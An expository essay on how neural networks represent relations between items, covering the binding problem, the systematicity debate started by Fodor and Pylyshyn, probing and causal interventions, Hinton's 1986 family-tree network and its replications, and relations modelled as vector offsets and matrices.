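# How the hidden layers of neural networks represent relations between items

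## What it takes for a list of numbers to stand for a relation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple, interconnected units. Such networks now translate texts, write software and answer questions, and many of those questions depend on relations between items, such as who is whose aunt, which of two numbers is larger, or who chased whom. Yet the networks contain only numbers, with no symbol for "aunt" or "larger than". Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about how those numbers can stand for a relation since the 1980s, when neural network research was called connectionism.

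### Units, weights and codes

A unit is the smallest part of a network. At any moment it has an activity, which is a number. Connections link it to other units, and each connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. To compute a unit's activity, the network multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. For example, incoming activities of 1 and 0.5 with weights of 2 and −3 give a total of 0.5.

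Designers usually arrange the units in layers. The input layer holds the question in numerical form, the output layer holds the answer, and one or more hidden layers lie between them. The activities that an input produces in a hidden layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which is the network's hidden code for that input.

A network's hidden code develops during training. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. The standard method for this calculation, backpropagation, works backwards from the error at the output through the hidden layers. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next example, often for many thousands of rounds. The designers specify the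 inputs and the correct answers but don't directly choose the hidden code, so even they have to do research to find out how the network encodes a relation.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways in which units can stand for items. In a local representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. In the paper's example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With local units, this changes the weights from the chimpanzee unit but not those from the gorilla unit. Suppose instead that chimpanzee is the pattern (1, 1, 0) and gorilla is (1, 0, 1), and that learning raises the weight from each active chimpanzee unit to a "likes onions" unit by 0.5. The chimpanzee pattern then adds 1.0 to that unit's input, and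 the gorilla pattern adds 0.5 because it shares the first unit, even though the network was taught nothing about gorillas. If the network later learns that other apes dislike onions, corrections lower the weight from the shared unit, and liking onions becomes associated with the features that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

Similar items get similar codes, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other. This helps a great deal with single items, but relations are harder to represent.

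### Why adding the words up fails

We can represent three words with short vectors: dogs = (2, 0, 1), chase = (0, 3, 1), cats = (1, 1, 0). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add its word vectors, which gives (3, 4, 2) for both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Longer vectors don't help, because addition ignores order. The sum records which items are involved but not who did what to whom.

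The sum does not record roles. A role is a position in a structure, such as the one who chases, and a filler is the item that occupies it. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) breaks "Mary gave the book to John" into three role-filler pairs, with Mary as the giver, John as the receiver, and the book as the object that changes hands. Programmers make the same distinction between variables and their values. Binding means recording which filler goes with which role, and the binding problem is how a network can do this using only activities and weights. The same role must also be able to take different fillers in different situations. *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge* (2019) notes the importance of this ability, which researchers traditionally thought connectionist models lacked.

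One solution is to give each role its own group of units. Hinton and colleagues put the pattern for chimpanzees in an "agent" module, for the one who acts, and the pattern for onions in a "patient" module, for the one acted on. With the vectors above, and leaving the verb aside, "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0) and "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1). These codes differ, so they preserve the binding of each animal to its role. But dogs as agents and dogs as patients are now represented on different units with different outgoing connections, and training one set of connections does not change the other. Unless something else links the two modules, the network has to learn about dogs twice. The modules need not be fully separate, though. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (2021), which addresses the same problem in brains, includes a hypothesis in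 which the units for agents and the units for patients overlap.

Another solution is a conjunctive code, in which some units respond to a combination such as John-as-agent but to neither of its parts alone. Fodor and Pylyshyn, two critics of connectionism, examined this idea in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). "John loves Mary" would be the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This works for one sentence at a time, but when "Bill hates Sally" is added, the combined set contains John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, and both verbs. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" produces the same set. Telling the two apart requires finer units, such as one for an agent who loves Mary, and the number of units soon becomes unmanageable. A vocabulary of 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs already gives 100 million combinations of agent, verb and patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn add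 that even then the code would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

Their deeper objection is that a unit for John-as-agent is no more related to a unit for John-as-patient than to any other unit. The two labels share the word "John", but labels are for human readers and don't affect how the network runs. Paul Smolensky later proposed building the combinations arithmetically, by multiplying the vector for each filler, such as John, with the vector for its role, such as agent, and adding up the products. Critics of this method, called the tensor product representation, replied that the result has no real constituents.

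### Relations in the weights and relations in the activity

The examples so far have mixed two different tasks. One is to store a lasting relation, such as who is whose aunt, which appears repeatedly in the training data. The other is to hold a relation that appears for the first time in the current input, such as who has just chased whom.

A network can store a lasting relation in its weights. Hinton and colleagues explain that in a distributed memory an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere. The weights allow the network to re-create it when given a suitable cue, and each weight helps to store many patterns, so no single place holds a particular fact. But the weights of an ordinary trained network stay fixed while it processes an input, so they cannot record a relation it has just read. They are the same after "dogs chase cats" as after "cats chase dogs". Any difference between the two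 has to show up in the activities, which must therefore bind each animal to its role.

Success at one demand therefore tells us little about success at the other. A network could answer every question about a family it was trained on, yet be unable to represent a new family described in a paragraph of text. The first demand also raises the question of where to represent items, because a network that stores a fact in its weights must still represent the people involved while using it. In a footnote, Hinton and colleagues consider asking a network to retrieve John's father. The network must represent John in order to find the father, but if the two people are alternative patterns over the same units, those units cannot represent both at once.

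### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to show that the mind, at the level psychology describes, is not a connectionist network, a larger aim than pointing out faults in particular codes. Their best-known argument is as follows.

Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". In general, a mind that can represent aRb, where a and b are items and R is a relation, can also represent bRa. The paper calls this property systematicity. It concerns what a mind can represent, not what is true, since Anna may be Ben's aunt without Ben being Anna's. A mind could conceivably lack this property. A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers never have such gaps. The paper calls a mind with these gaps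 "punctate" and conjectures that animal minds aren't punctate either, so a creature that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

They started from systematicity because it is a more modest premise than the one behind an older argument, which relied on people's ability to understand indefinitely many sentences. Connectionists could reject that argument by denying that human abilities are unbounded. *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the newer premise against critics who hold that thought is not systematic or that the claim makes no clear sense.

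A simple example of a symbol system, also called a Classical system, is a machine that writes expressions on a tape and writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. When "A&B" is on the tape, "A" is there too, as part of the longer expression. This design provides compositionality, the dependence of a whole's meaning on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. It also provides systematicity, since a machine that can write aRb must have a, b, R and a rule for combining them, which is all it needs to write bRa. The rule for drawing conclusions is general too, because it depends only on an expression's form.

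Symbol systems are systematic by default, but they don't have to be, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. One can build a symbol system with gaps, for instance by adding a clause to the grammar that lets only Ann introduce people to one another. But the clause makes the grammar longer, and someone would have to explain why it is there.

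Fodor and Pylyshyn next argue that networks have no such default. They draw a small network with one node each for A&B, A and B, in which the A&B node excites the other two. This network also gets from A&B to A, but the A&B node only causes activity in the A node and does not contain it. One could leave out the A node, or build a network with a node for aRb and none for bRa, without breaking any rule of network design. If every human mind has both abilities, the design does not explain why.

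Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. They can leave systematicity unexplained, or they can wire the network to behave as a symbol system, with symbols that have parts and processes that respond to those parts. The authors accept that a network can be wired this way, but then the symbol system explains the systematicity, and the network is only the hardware on which it runs.

### A list of four sentences

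Training a network to get both aRb and bRa right would not answer the challenge, as Goodale and Mascarenhas show with a tiny language whose only sentences are aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Suppose a population of minds speaks this language, and each mind stores the four sentences as a list of unanalysed wholes. Each mind would behave perfectly systematically, and a list is probably even the most efficient way to store so small a language.

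A list of the four sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb cannot explain why all the minds have these four, because removing bRa leaves a list of three that is just as good a list. The rule "a term, then R, then a term", applied to the terms a and b, yields these four sentences and no others, and removing bRa from its output would require adding an exception. The rule also predicts that adding a third term, c, will give nine sentences at once, whereas the list would need five separate new entries. The minds may well use a list, but explaining the pattern across minds still requires a description that mentions the parts of the sentences.

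How much needs explaining depends on how many thoughts a system can have. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, imagines an insect that can have only four thoughts, each with its own unit: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Evolution could have supplied the four units separately, leaving nothing more to explain. Humans have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, and it is hard to believe that evolution supplied them one by one. It could have supplied an architecture that makes them systematic, but we would still need to explain which architecture does this.

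### Where critics found the argument weak

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument seems to prove too much. Its steps about networks also apply to networks that implement symbol systems. If the steps were sound, even those networks would lack compositional meaning, but everyone in the debate agrees that they have it. Chalmers suspects that the error is in the move from single nodes to distributed codes, which Fodor and Pylyshyn make quickly, saying that nothing relevant changes if each node is really a pattern over several units.

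Lormand agrees with the 1988 paper's final conclusion but explains how distributed codes affect its argument. If aRb and bRa occupy two separate groups of units, the first group does not guarantee that the second exists, and the argument goes through as before. But distributed codes usually overlap. When aRb and bRa are two patterns over the same units, a network that can produce the first already has all the hardware for the second. Its weights must still allow both patterns, and he sees no reason in the 1988 paper why this should be impossible to ensure in a general and principled way. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object instead that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so the two camps could not be divided over whether to have structure at all.

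Fodor and Brian McLaughlin, whom Chalmers quotes at length, replied in 1990. They were willing to suppose that someone could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but they said the same architecture would equally allow a network that represents aRb if and only if it represents some unrelated zSq. They argued that connectionists had to show how systematicity could be a law, and had so far shown only that it was possible. Chalmers argues that the test should instead be whether a system of the right kind reliably becomes systematic across the conditions in which it might develop, since a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He admits that connectionists had no account of development that would show this.

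That seems to me the fairest place to leave the 1988 argument.

The argument does not prove that networks cannot be systematic, because it never addresses overlapping codes. It is stronger as a demand for an explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that this demand remains unmet in 2026, and that making networks systematic has so far always required strong constraints on the architecture.

### Parts as pieces and parts on request

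The argument assumes that a structured code must contain its parts, as the tape does. Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, questioned this by separating two kinds of compositionality. In the concatenative kind, the code for a whole contains the codes for its parts, as the formula "P&Q" contains the letter "P". The functional kind requires only general and reliable procedures for building the code of a whole from its parts and for recovering the parts from it, so the code itself need not contain them.

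His example comes from logic, where Gödel numbering assigns a number to every formula. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5, the code for "not P" is the first prime number raised to the power 3, multiplied by the second prime raised to the power 5, or 2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944. Dividing out the twos and threes and counting them recovers the parts, even though neither a 3 nor a 5 appears in the numeral 1944. The code also keeps track of order, since swapping the two signs gives 2⁵ × 3³ = 864.

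From here on, structure is explicit when the parts appear as separate pieces of the code, and implicit when they don't but can still be recovered or used. The two-module code for dogs and cats has explicit structure, and the code 1944 has implicit structure. Van Gelder sums up the connectionist option in the slogan that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He adds that connectionists had barely begun the hard part, building processes that respond systematically to implicit structure.

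Lormand doubts that implicit structure is enough to represent a relation. Suppose a system stores the belief that there is a cup with coffee and white sugar as a single blob, then uses that belief to plan breakfast. It must regenerate something for the cup and something for the coffee and sugar, and keep the two tied together while it plans. He says the system then has a symbol with parts, and the blob was only an abbreviation for it. This is a good objection to any network that unpacks its codes before using them. Whether all networks must do so is an empirical question, and Chalmers reports one that did not. It turned the codes of active sentences directly into the codes of passive ones.

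### How new is a new sentence?

If a network shows systematicity in how it handles unfamiliar combinations, it matters how unfamiliar they are. *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) distinguishes three degrees of systematicity by comparing the test sentences with the training sentences.

A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word appeared in the same position somewhere in training. For example, a weakly systematic network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" can handle "Mary loves John". That sentence is new, but the training sentences included Mary as a subject and John as an object.

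Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside sentences. The network can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", as long as its training included a simple sentence with Tom as the object, such as "Jane saw Tom".

Strong systematicity requires a network to handle words in positions where they never occurred in training, whether in simple or embedded sentences. Hadley illustrates the human standard with a girl at the zoo whose mother points and says "this is an otter". Soon afterwards the girl remarks that this otter is chasing the other one, though she has never heard "otter" used as a subject. Under the 1992 version of the definition, a system can be strongly systematic without having encountered embedded clauses. The 1994 version requires success on these too.

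The distinction can make a high test score less impressive. Mark St. John and James McClelland trained a network to assign meanings to active and passive sentences built from 10 nouns and 10 verbs. They used 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences for training, and the network was right on 97% of the other 250. Hadley points out that each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A noun would be missing from a position throughout training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the split was random, as it appears to have been. The training sentences therefore almost certainly included every word in every position, so the 97% score is evidence only of weak systematicity.

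Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that the usual networks of the time could not achieve the strong kind. The two-module code shows one reason why. If "otter" has only ever appeared in the patient module, training has not adjusted the weights that lead from its pattern in the agent module. Phillips also held that the choice between concatenative and functional compositionality was not the critical issue. The otter example supports him to some extent, because the two-module code represents its parts explicitly and may still fail. Researchers now use the term "compositional generalisation" for correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts, and they test for it by holding chosen combinations out of training.

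### From behaviour to what is inside

Even strongly systematic performance does not by itself meet the 1988 challenge, which concerned representational systematicity, or how a network's internal codes are built. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that many benchmarks claiming to answer the challenge instead test behavioural systematicity, or whether a network gives correct outputs on new combinations.

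A network may pass a test of relational reasoning without having systematic representations, or fail it despite having them. Some animals pass a test meant to show that they grasp "same" and "different", in which they match a pair of identical shapes with another identical pair. Vegner and colleagues recall later experiments in which certain animals were responding to the amount of variety in a display, without reasoning about relations. A network may find a similar shortcut in a badly designed test. Conversely, a small child may not search for a hidden toy because she is bored, although she knows it still exists. Likewise, one layer of a network may have well-structured codes that a later component fails to use. If a network passes a test that really does demand systematicity, Vegner and colleagues count that as evidence for systematic representations on Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, but they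 want to examine the inside of the network before considering the question settled.

Researchers often examine hidden codes with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the code. To find out whether a network encodes who did the chasing, a researcher collects its hidden codes for many sentences, trains the probe to identify the chaser from each code, and tests it on sentences not used in training. If the probe does well, the code contains that information.

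A probe can find information in a hidden layer that the network doesn't use. Suppose the layer has three units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the network computes its answer as 2h₁ − h₂. If h₃ is 1 whenever dogs do the chasing and 0 otherwise, a probe that reads h₃ will be right every time, even though h₃ has no effect on the answer. A flexible probe may also do part of the computation itself. Suppose a property holds when exactly one of two units is on. The codes with the property are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the codes without it are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and both pairs have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). A nonlinear probe can learn to tell the pairs apart, but *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* warns that in cases of this form the property has no typical pattern.

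To show that a network uses part of its hidden code, a researcher has to change that part and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. This is called a causal intervention. Changing h₃ from 1 to 0 leaves the answer the same, so the network doesn't use the information the probe found there to produce its answer. Suppose instead that a researcher changes only the part of the code that supposedly marks the chaser, and the network now answers "cats" instead of "dogs" while its other answers stay the same. This shows that the network was using that part to identify the chaser. The prediction has to be specific because almost any damage to a code will change the output somehow.

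Fodor and Pylyshyn had already set this standard for symbol systems, requiring that the structure of a system's expressions cause its behaviour. They did not count a machine as Classical if it had structured expressions but its operation did not depend on their structure. Chalmers imagines an opponent who applies the same standard to distributed codes, granting that they may contain compositional information but asking, "But can you use it?" An intervention can answer that question for the sentences on which it is tested. If it works for sentences about dogs and cats, the next step is to test it on another animal, such as an otter.

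## Hinton's family-tree network: kinship in six hidden units

Two years before Fodor and Pylyshyn published their challenge, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network small enough to inspect unit by unit on family relationships. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) wanted to find out whether a network could develop useful codes for people on its own. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenter had given similar items similar patterns by hand, as with the chimpanzee and gorilla patterns above. The family relationships are lasting ones. Colin's aunts are the same two people throughout training and testing, so the network can store the answer in its weights.

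### Two families of the same shape

The English family has twelve members. Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married and have a son, Colin, and a daughter, Charlotte. Arthur's wife is Margaret and Jennifer's husband is Charles. The Italian family has the same structure, so everyone has a counterpart. Victoria's is Lucia, and Colin's is Alfonso.

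Hinton wrote the family trees as facts of the form (person 1, relationship, person 2), such as (Colin, father, James), which means that Colin's father is James. The twelve relationships are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece, and they yield 104 facts. *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026), which still uses the two families for testing, gives the total as 112. The totals differ because Hinton counts a question with two answers, such as who Colin's uncles are, only once. Colin and Charlotte each have two uncles and two aunts, as do their Italian counterparts, which makes eight such questions.

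The network receives the first two terms of a fact and must produce the third. Each person has one input unit, and so does each relationship. To ask about Colin's aunts, the program switches on the Colin unit and the aunt unit and leaves the other 34 off. Any two people are therefore equally similar at the input, which doesn't indicate that Colin is English, male, young or Charlotte's brother. Hinton compares this to words, whose forms reveal very little about how similar their meanings are.

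### From 36 inputs to 24 outputs

The 24 person units connect to a group of six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units connect to another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units. The central layer feeds another layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each possible person 2. Every unit in a group connects to every unit in the next group, which makes 576 connections. Each unit turns its total input x into an activity between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

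The groups of six units are bottlenecks. The network has to encode each person in six numbers, and the rest of the network gets information about that person only through those numbers.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and kept four for testing. The weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. In each of 1,500 sweeps, the program went through all 100 facts, added up the corrections, and then changed the weights. By the end, the network answered all the training questions correctly, with activities above 0.8 in the output units for correct answers and below 0.2 in all the others.

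After each change, the program also shrank every weight by 0.2%. This weight decay made the weights easier to interpret, but it slowed the learning, which took only 573 sweeps without it. Over 1,500 sweeps, a weight that did nothing to reduce the error would shrink to about 5% of its original size, so a weight that is still large at the end must have been useful. Hinton did not run the kind of causal intervention described above, but weight decay provides some evidence that the network uses the features he found.

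### What the six person units encode

Hinton examined the weights from the 24 people to their six hidden units to see which people activate each unit. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family a person belongs to. Neither the input nor the training facts state these features. The network learned them because they help predict the answers.

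Hinton describes a unit by the set of people who activate it, without having to claim that the unit "means" something like the oldest generation. Each unit splits the 24 people into two groups, with some borderline cases, and a good code is a collection of splits that makes the regularities of the families easy to express.

No person unit encodes sex. According to Hinton, this is probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is female and a nephew is male, whoever person 1 is, so the sex of person 1 adds no information. One of the six relationship units only predicts the answer's sex. Person 1's sex would have mattered if the relationships had included "spouse", because the network would have needed Arthur's sex to predict that his spouse is a woman.

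### Colin's aunts, feature by feature

Hinton calls the steps between question and answer micro-inferences, each of which uses some features of the question to predict some features of the answer. In his example, a unit becomes active when person 1 is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, as "husband" does in these conventional families. The unit then supports the prediction that person 2 is old.

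A single unit can do this. Suppose its connections from a unit for "old" and a unit for "same age" each have a weight of 4, and it also receives a constant input of −6. If both units are fully active, its total input is 2 and its activity is 0.88. If only one is, the total is −2 and the activity is 0.12.

Hinton labels units only in the first hidden layer, so the following steps for Colin's aunts illustrate the principle and are not a reading of the actual weights:

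- Colin is English, so the answer is English. This reduces 24 candidates to 12.
- The relationship is "aunt", so the answer is female, which leaves six.
- Colin belongs to the youngest generation and aunts are one generation up, which leaves Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer.
- Victoria is Colin's mother, so the network has to suppress her and keep Margaret and Jennifer.

The same steps also find Charlotte's aunts and, with the nationality changed, those of Alfonso and Sophia. A network with one unit for each fact would need 104 units and would have no basis for answering questions outside its training data.

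The example also shows that micro-inferences can fall far short of a definition. Every aunt in these trees belongs to the middle generation, so the network could ignore Colin's generation. Victoria and Lucia are nobody's aunts, so the input "aunt" can suppress any feature those two share. Training doesn't force the network to represent an aunt as a parent's sister or an uncle's wife. But a father is always one generation above his child, so to answer questions about fathers, the network has to combine the relationship with the person's generation and branch.

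In this design, the relationship is a pattern that feeds into the central layer, as the person is. Alberto Paccanaro and Hinton later used the same family trees for a method in which each relationship is an operation on a person's code.

### Four held-out facts

Hinton trained and tested the network twice, starting from different random weights. One run answered all four held-out questions correctly, and the other answered three. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. The activities were less clearly separated than for the training facts. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the same experiment in *Nature* and mentions only that the network generalises correctly to the four facts.

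Guessing cannot explain these scores, because choosing at random among 24 people would almost never give three right answers out of four. But the scores are weak evidence of how reliable the network is. A network that gets half of all unseen facts right would still have a 5 in 16 chance of scoring at least three out of four. The second run adds less evidence than it seems to, because it used the same four questions.

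A replication, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, supports this caution. It trained a network with Hinton's layer sizes ten times, holding out four randomly chosen facts each time. On average the network got 1.9 of the four right, and no run got all four, even under a more lenient rule that required only that the most active output unit be a correct answer. However, the average includes four runs that never fully learned the training facts, and the replication used different unit functions, a different error measure and a slightly different family tree. The lower score could therefore come from the training method, or Hinton's four facts may have been easy ones.

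The same programmers did find nationality, generation and branch in the hidden codes, though less neatly arranged. In the run they show, three units separate the English from the Italians, two encode generation, and three encode branch, with some units encoding more than one feature. The features seem more robust than the assignment of one feature to one unit.

Even a few correct answers matter, because direct associations between inputs and outputs would favor wrong answers. Suppose the held-out fact is that Victoria's father is Christopher. During training, the Victoria input occurs with James (her husband), Penelope, Arthur, Colin and Charlotte, but never with Christopher. The father input occurs twice with James, who is the father of Colin and Charlotte, twice with Andrew, and only once with Christopher. James is the only person associated with both inputs, so a network that only added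 up these associations would give Victoria's husband as her father.

Hinton notes that in each of his tests, person 1 was negatively correlated with the right answer because it had occurred in training only with other answers. To identify Victoria's father, a network has to use what she shares with other people. Her brother Arthur's father is Christopher, and her Italian counterpart Lucia's father is Roberto, Christopher's counterpart. If Victoria's code resembles Arthur's and Lucia's, the connections that produce the right answers for them will tend to produce Christopher for her.

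### Why English and Italian relatives share a code

Most of the six person units ignore nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart have similar codes. *Learning to See Analogies* describes the network's success on the missing facts as "arguably by analogy" between the families. There is some sign of this in the test outputs, since in all four cases the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family.

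A unit that encodes generation in both families lets the network use the same micro-inferences for both. But this efficiency alone doesn't explain how training arrives at a shared code, since the two families have no members in common and backpropagation only reduces the error on each fact.

Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017) worked out the process on a tiny task in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*. The network learns which letters can come before R and L, and before their Greek equivalents ρ and λ. R can follow P or D, and L can follow P or S. Likewise, ρ can follow π or δ, and λ can follow π or σ.

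Partway through training, the network has learned to keep the alphabets apart but not to distinguish R from L, so it gives D and S an activity of 0.5 in both cases. Suppose one hidden unit, because of its random starting weights, responds positively to R and ρ and negatively to L and λ. When the input is R, D should be higher and S lower, so training strengthens the unit's connection to D and weakens its connection to S. When the input is L, the errors and the unit's activity are both reversed, so the weights change in the same direction as before. Training on the Greek examples changes the unit's connections to δ and σ in the same way, so an accidental similarity between R and ρ becomes a feature that the network uses in both alphabets.

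A network whose units only add and multiply loses this shared feature by the end of training, because R must leave the Greek outputs at exactly zero. If the output units replace negative totals with zero, the network can keep the feature and push the totals for the unwanted alphabet below zero, which it did in about 75% of runs.

Lampinen and colleagues then returned to the family trees and trained 100 networks from different random starts, each with a single hidden layer of 12 units. They made sharing harder by giving the families separate relationship inputs, as if one used "uncle" and the other "zio". They broke the first layer's mapping into components, each with a pattern of weights over the inputs, and checked whether each component treated the English inputs like the corresponding Italian ones. They counted a match only if it was closer than 95% of those obtained by shuffling the weights.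 Every network had at least one matching component, and the median was four. By chance alone, about 54% of the networks would have had none.

They also found a second analogy. The family tree keeps its shape if we swap left and right and change everyone's sex, so that Victoria corresponds to Marco, James's usual counterpart, instead of Lucia. Components matching this flipped version were about as common as those matching the straightforward one. Hinton's network used the same "father" input for both families, which favours the straightforward version. His finding of shared codes is thus much better supported than his test score, which rested on four questions.

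### John as agent and John as patient

Each person has two codes in this network. It represents Christopher as a pattern over the six person units near the input when he is person 1, and as a pattern over the six units just before the output when he is the answer. Hinton chose to use separate groups of units for separate roles, like the agent and patient modules described earlier. Each unit stands for a feature of whoever fills its role, such as "the agent is male".

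He names two apparent problems with this arrangement. It seems wasteful, because the network needs several codes for the same person. It is also unclear how anyone could tell that John in "John hit Mary" has anything to do with John in "Mary divorced John". A conventional computer program has neither problem, since it uses the same symbol for John everywhere and adds a label for his role.

Hinton answers the charge of waste by considering how facts are retrieved from memory. Suppose we want to retrieve a stored fact and remember only that John was the agent. The cue should retrieve facts in which John is the agent, and not those in which he appears only in another role. A network therefore needs a code for the combination of John and agent, even if it also stores the two separately. Hinton gives a similar example from reading. Looking up every word that contains c, i and p is an inefficient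 way to fill the gap in "c-ip". A reader needs a code for "c in first position", which can be completely different from the code for "c in fourth position".

This is a good argument for role-specific codes, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient. To address the problem of John's identity, Hinton proposes adding a standard code for each person and a mechanism that translates between it and the role-specific codes. He had described such a mechanism in 1981, but the family-tree network does not include it.

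### A new person needs a new unit

In *Relations between Variables* (2003), Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of networks like Hinton's, imagines that we learn that Dweezil is the sibling of Moon. We would conclude at once that Moon is the sibling of Dweezil, but Hinton's network would not.

The reason is that training corrects each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that the connection comes from. If Dweezil and Moon are new to the network, each needs a new input unit and a new output unit. Training on "Dweezil, sibling, Moon" changes the weights leading out of Dweezil's input unit and trains Moon's output unit to switch on. Moon's input unit is off throughout, so its outgoing weights do not change. When the network is then tested on Moon's sibling, those weights are still random, and Dweezil's output unit has been trained only to stay off.

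Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, generalises the point with the notion of a training space. A test item lies inside the space if the value of each of its input features appeared in training, even if the combination is new. It lies outside if any value is new, such as when a unit that was always off in training is active. Hinton's four test questions all lay inside, since the network had already learned many other facts about the people in them. Humans, however, easily apply words such as "sister" to families they have never met. In Hadley's terms, the experiment is evidence of weak systematicity at most.

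Hinton's discussion suggests a partial reply. If a network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to give her a code that includes "old", the existing micro-inferences will lead it to predict an old husband. The network could therefore infer many facts about Jane from a few. But she still needs her own input unit and some training before this works, and the reply does not help with Moon, whom the network has learned only as an answer.

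The network cannot learn about a new family from a description, because its input can encode only questions, not facts. It also does not have to determine who fills which role, because separate groups of input units encode the person and the relationship.

In 2024, Hinton said that he had introduced the network as a theory of how people learn what words mean (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*). The 1986 paper, however, called backpropagation highly implausible as a model of learning in real neural networks. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton also said that distributed codes avoid many of the combinatorial explosions that troubled symbolic AI because they share features.

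The abstract of Hinton's 2025 talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, describes the network as a "tiny language model". It says the network reconciled the theory that a word's meaning is a set of features with the theory that its meaning lies in its relations to other words. The experiment supports this claim well, because the network learned each person's features only from that person's relations to others. The abstract also describes today's large language models as descendants of the network. They too turn words into learned features and let those features interact to predict the next word, but they can also answer questions about a family they have just read about, which the 1986 network could not do.

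## Relations as linear maps: from linear relational embedding to language models

Hinton's family-tree network took a person and a relationship as input patterns. If each person is represented by a vector, a relation can instead be an operation on those vectors. For example, "father" can be an operation that turns Colin's vector into James's. To find Colin's father, a program applies the operation to Colin's vector and looks for the person whose vector is nearest to the result.

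### Adding an offset

The simplest way to represent a relation is as a fixed vector that is added to one item to reach the related item. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word vectors, learned by predicting words in large collections of text, in which king minus man plus woman is close to queen. Subtracting man from woman gives a vector that seems to represent the relation between a male word and its female counterpart.

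Later researchers were less impressed, partly because the usual test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Suppose king is (9, 1), man is (1, 1), woman is (1, 2) and queen is (8, 3). Then king − man + woman is (9, 2), which is 1 away from king and about 1.4 away from queen, so queen wins only because king is excluded. The linguist Tal Linzen reported in 2016 that scores fell sharply when the question words were allowed as answers.

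Offsets also cannot represent some relations exactly without giving different people the same vector. Colin and Charlotte have the same father, James. If adding the "father" offset to either of their vectors gives exactly James's vector, then Colin and Charlotte must have the same vector. Adding the "spouse" offset twice must lead back to the original person, so the offset must be zero and spouses must have the same vector.

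### Multiplying by a matrix

A matrix is a grid of weights. Multiplying a vector by it produces a new vector, in which each number is a weighted sum of the old numbers. A layer of units does this multiplication before it applies its fixed function.

In a small example, two numbers can represent each person. The first is positive for men and negative for women, and the second doubles with each generation back. Colin is (1, 1) and Charlotte is (−1, 1). The matrix R for "father" has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 2), so it turns any (x, y) into (y, 2y). It maps both Colin and Charlotte to (1, 2), the vector for their father James, and maps James to (2, 4), the vector for his father Andrew.

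Multiplying R by itself gives a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 4), which maps Colin directly to Andrew. R times R therefore represents "father of father", so "paternal grandfather" needs no separate definition. Two numbers per person aren't enough for the whole family, though. R would also wrongly map Victoria, (−1, 2), to Andrew as her father, so the vectors need another number for the branch of the family.

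I chose these numbers by hand. *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) introduced linear relational embedding, a method that learns both the vectors and the matrices from triples such as (Colin, father, James).

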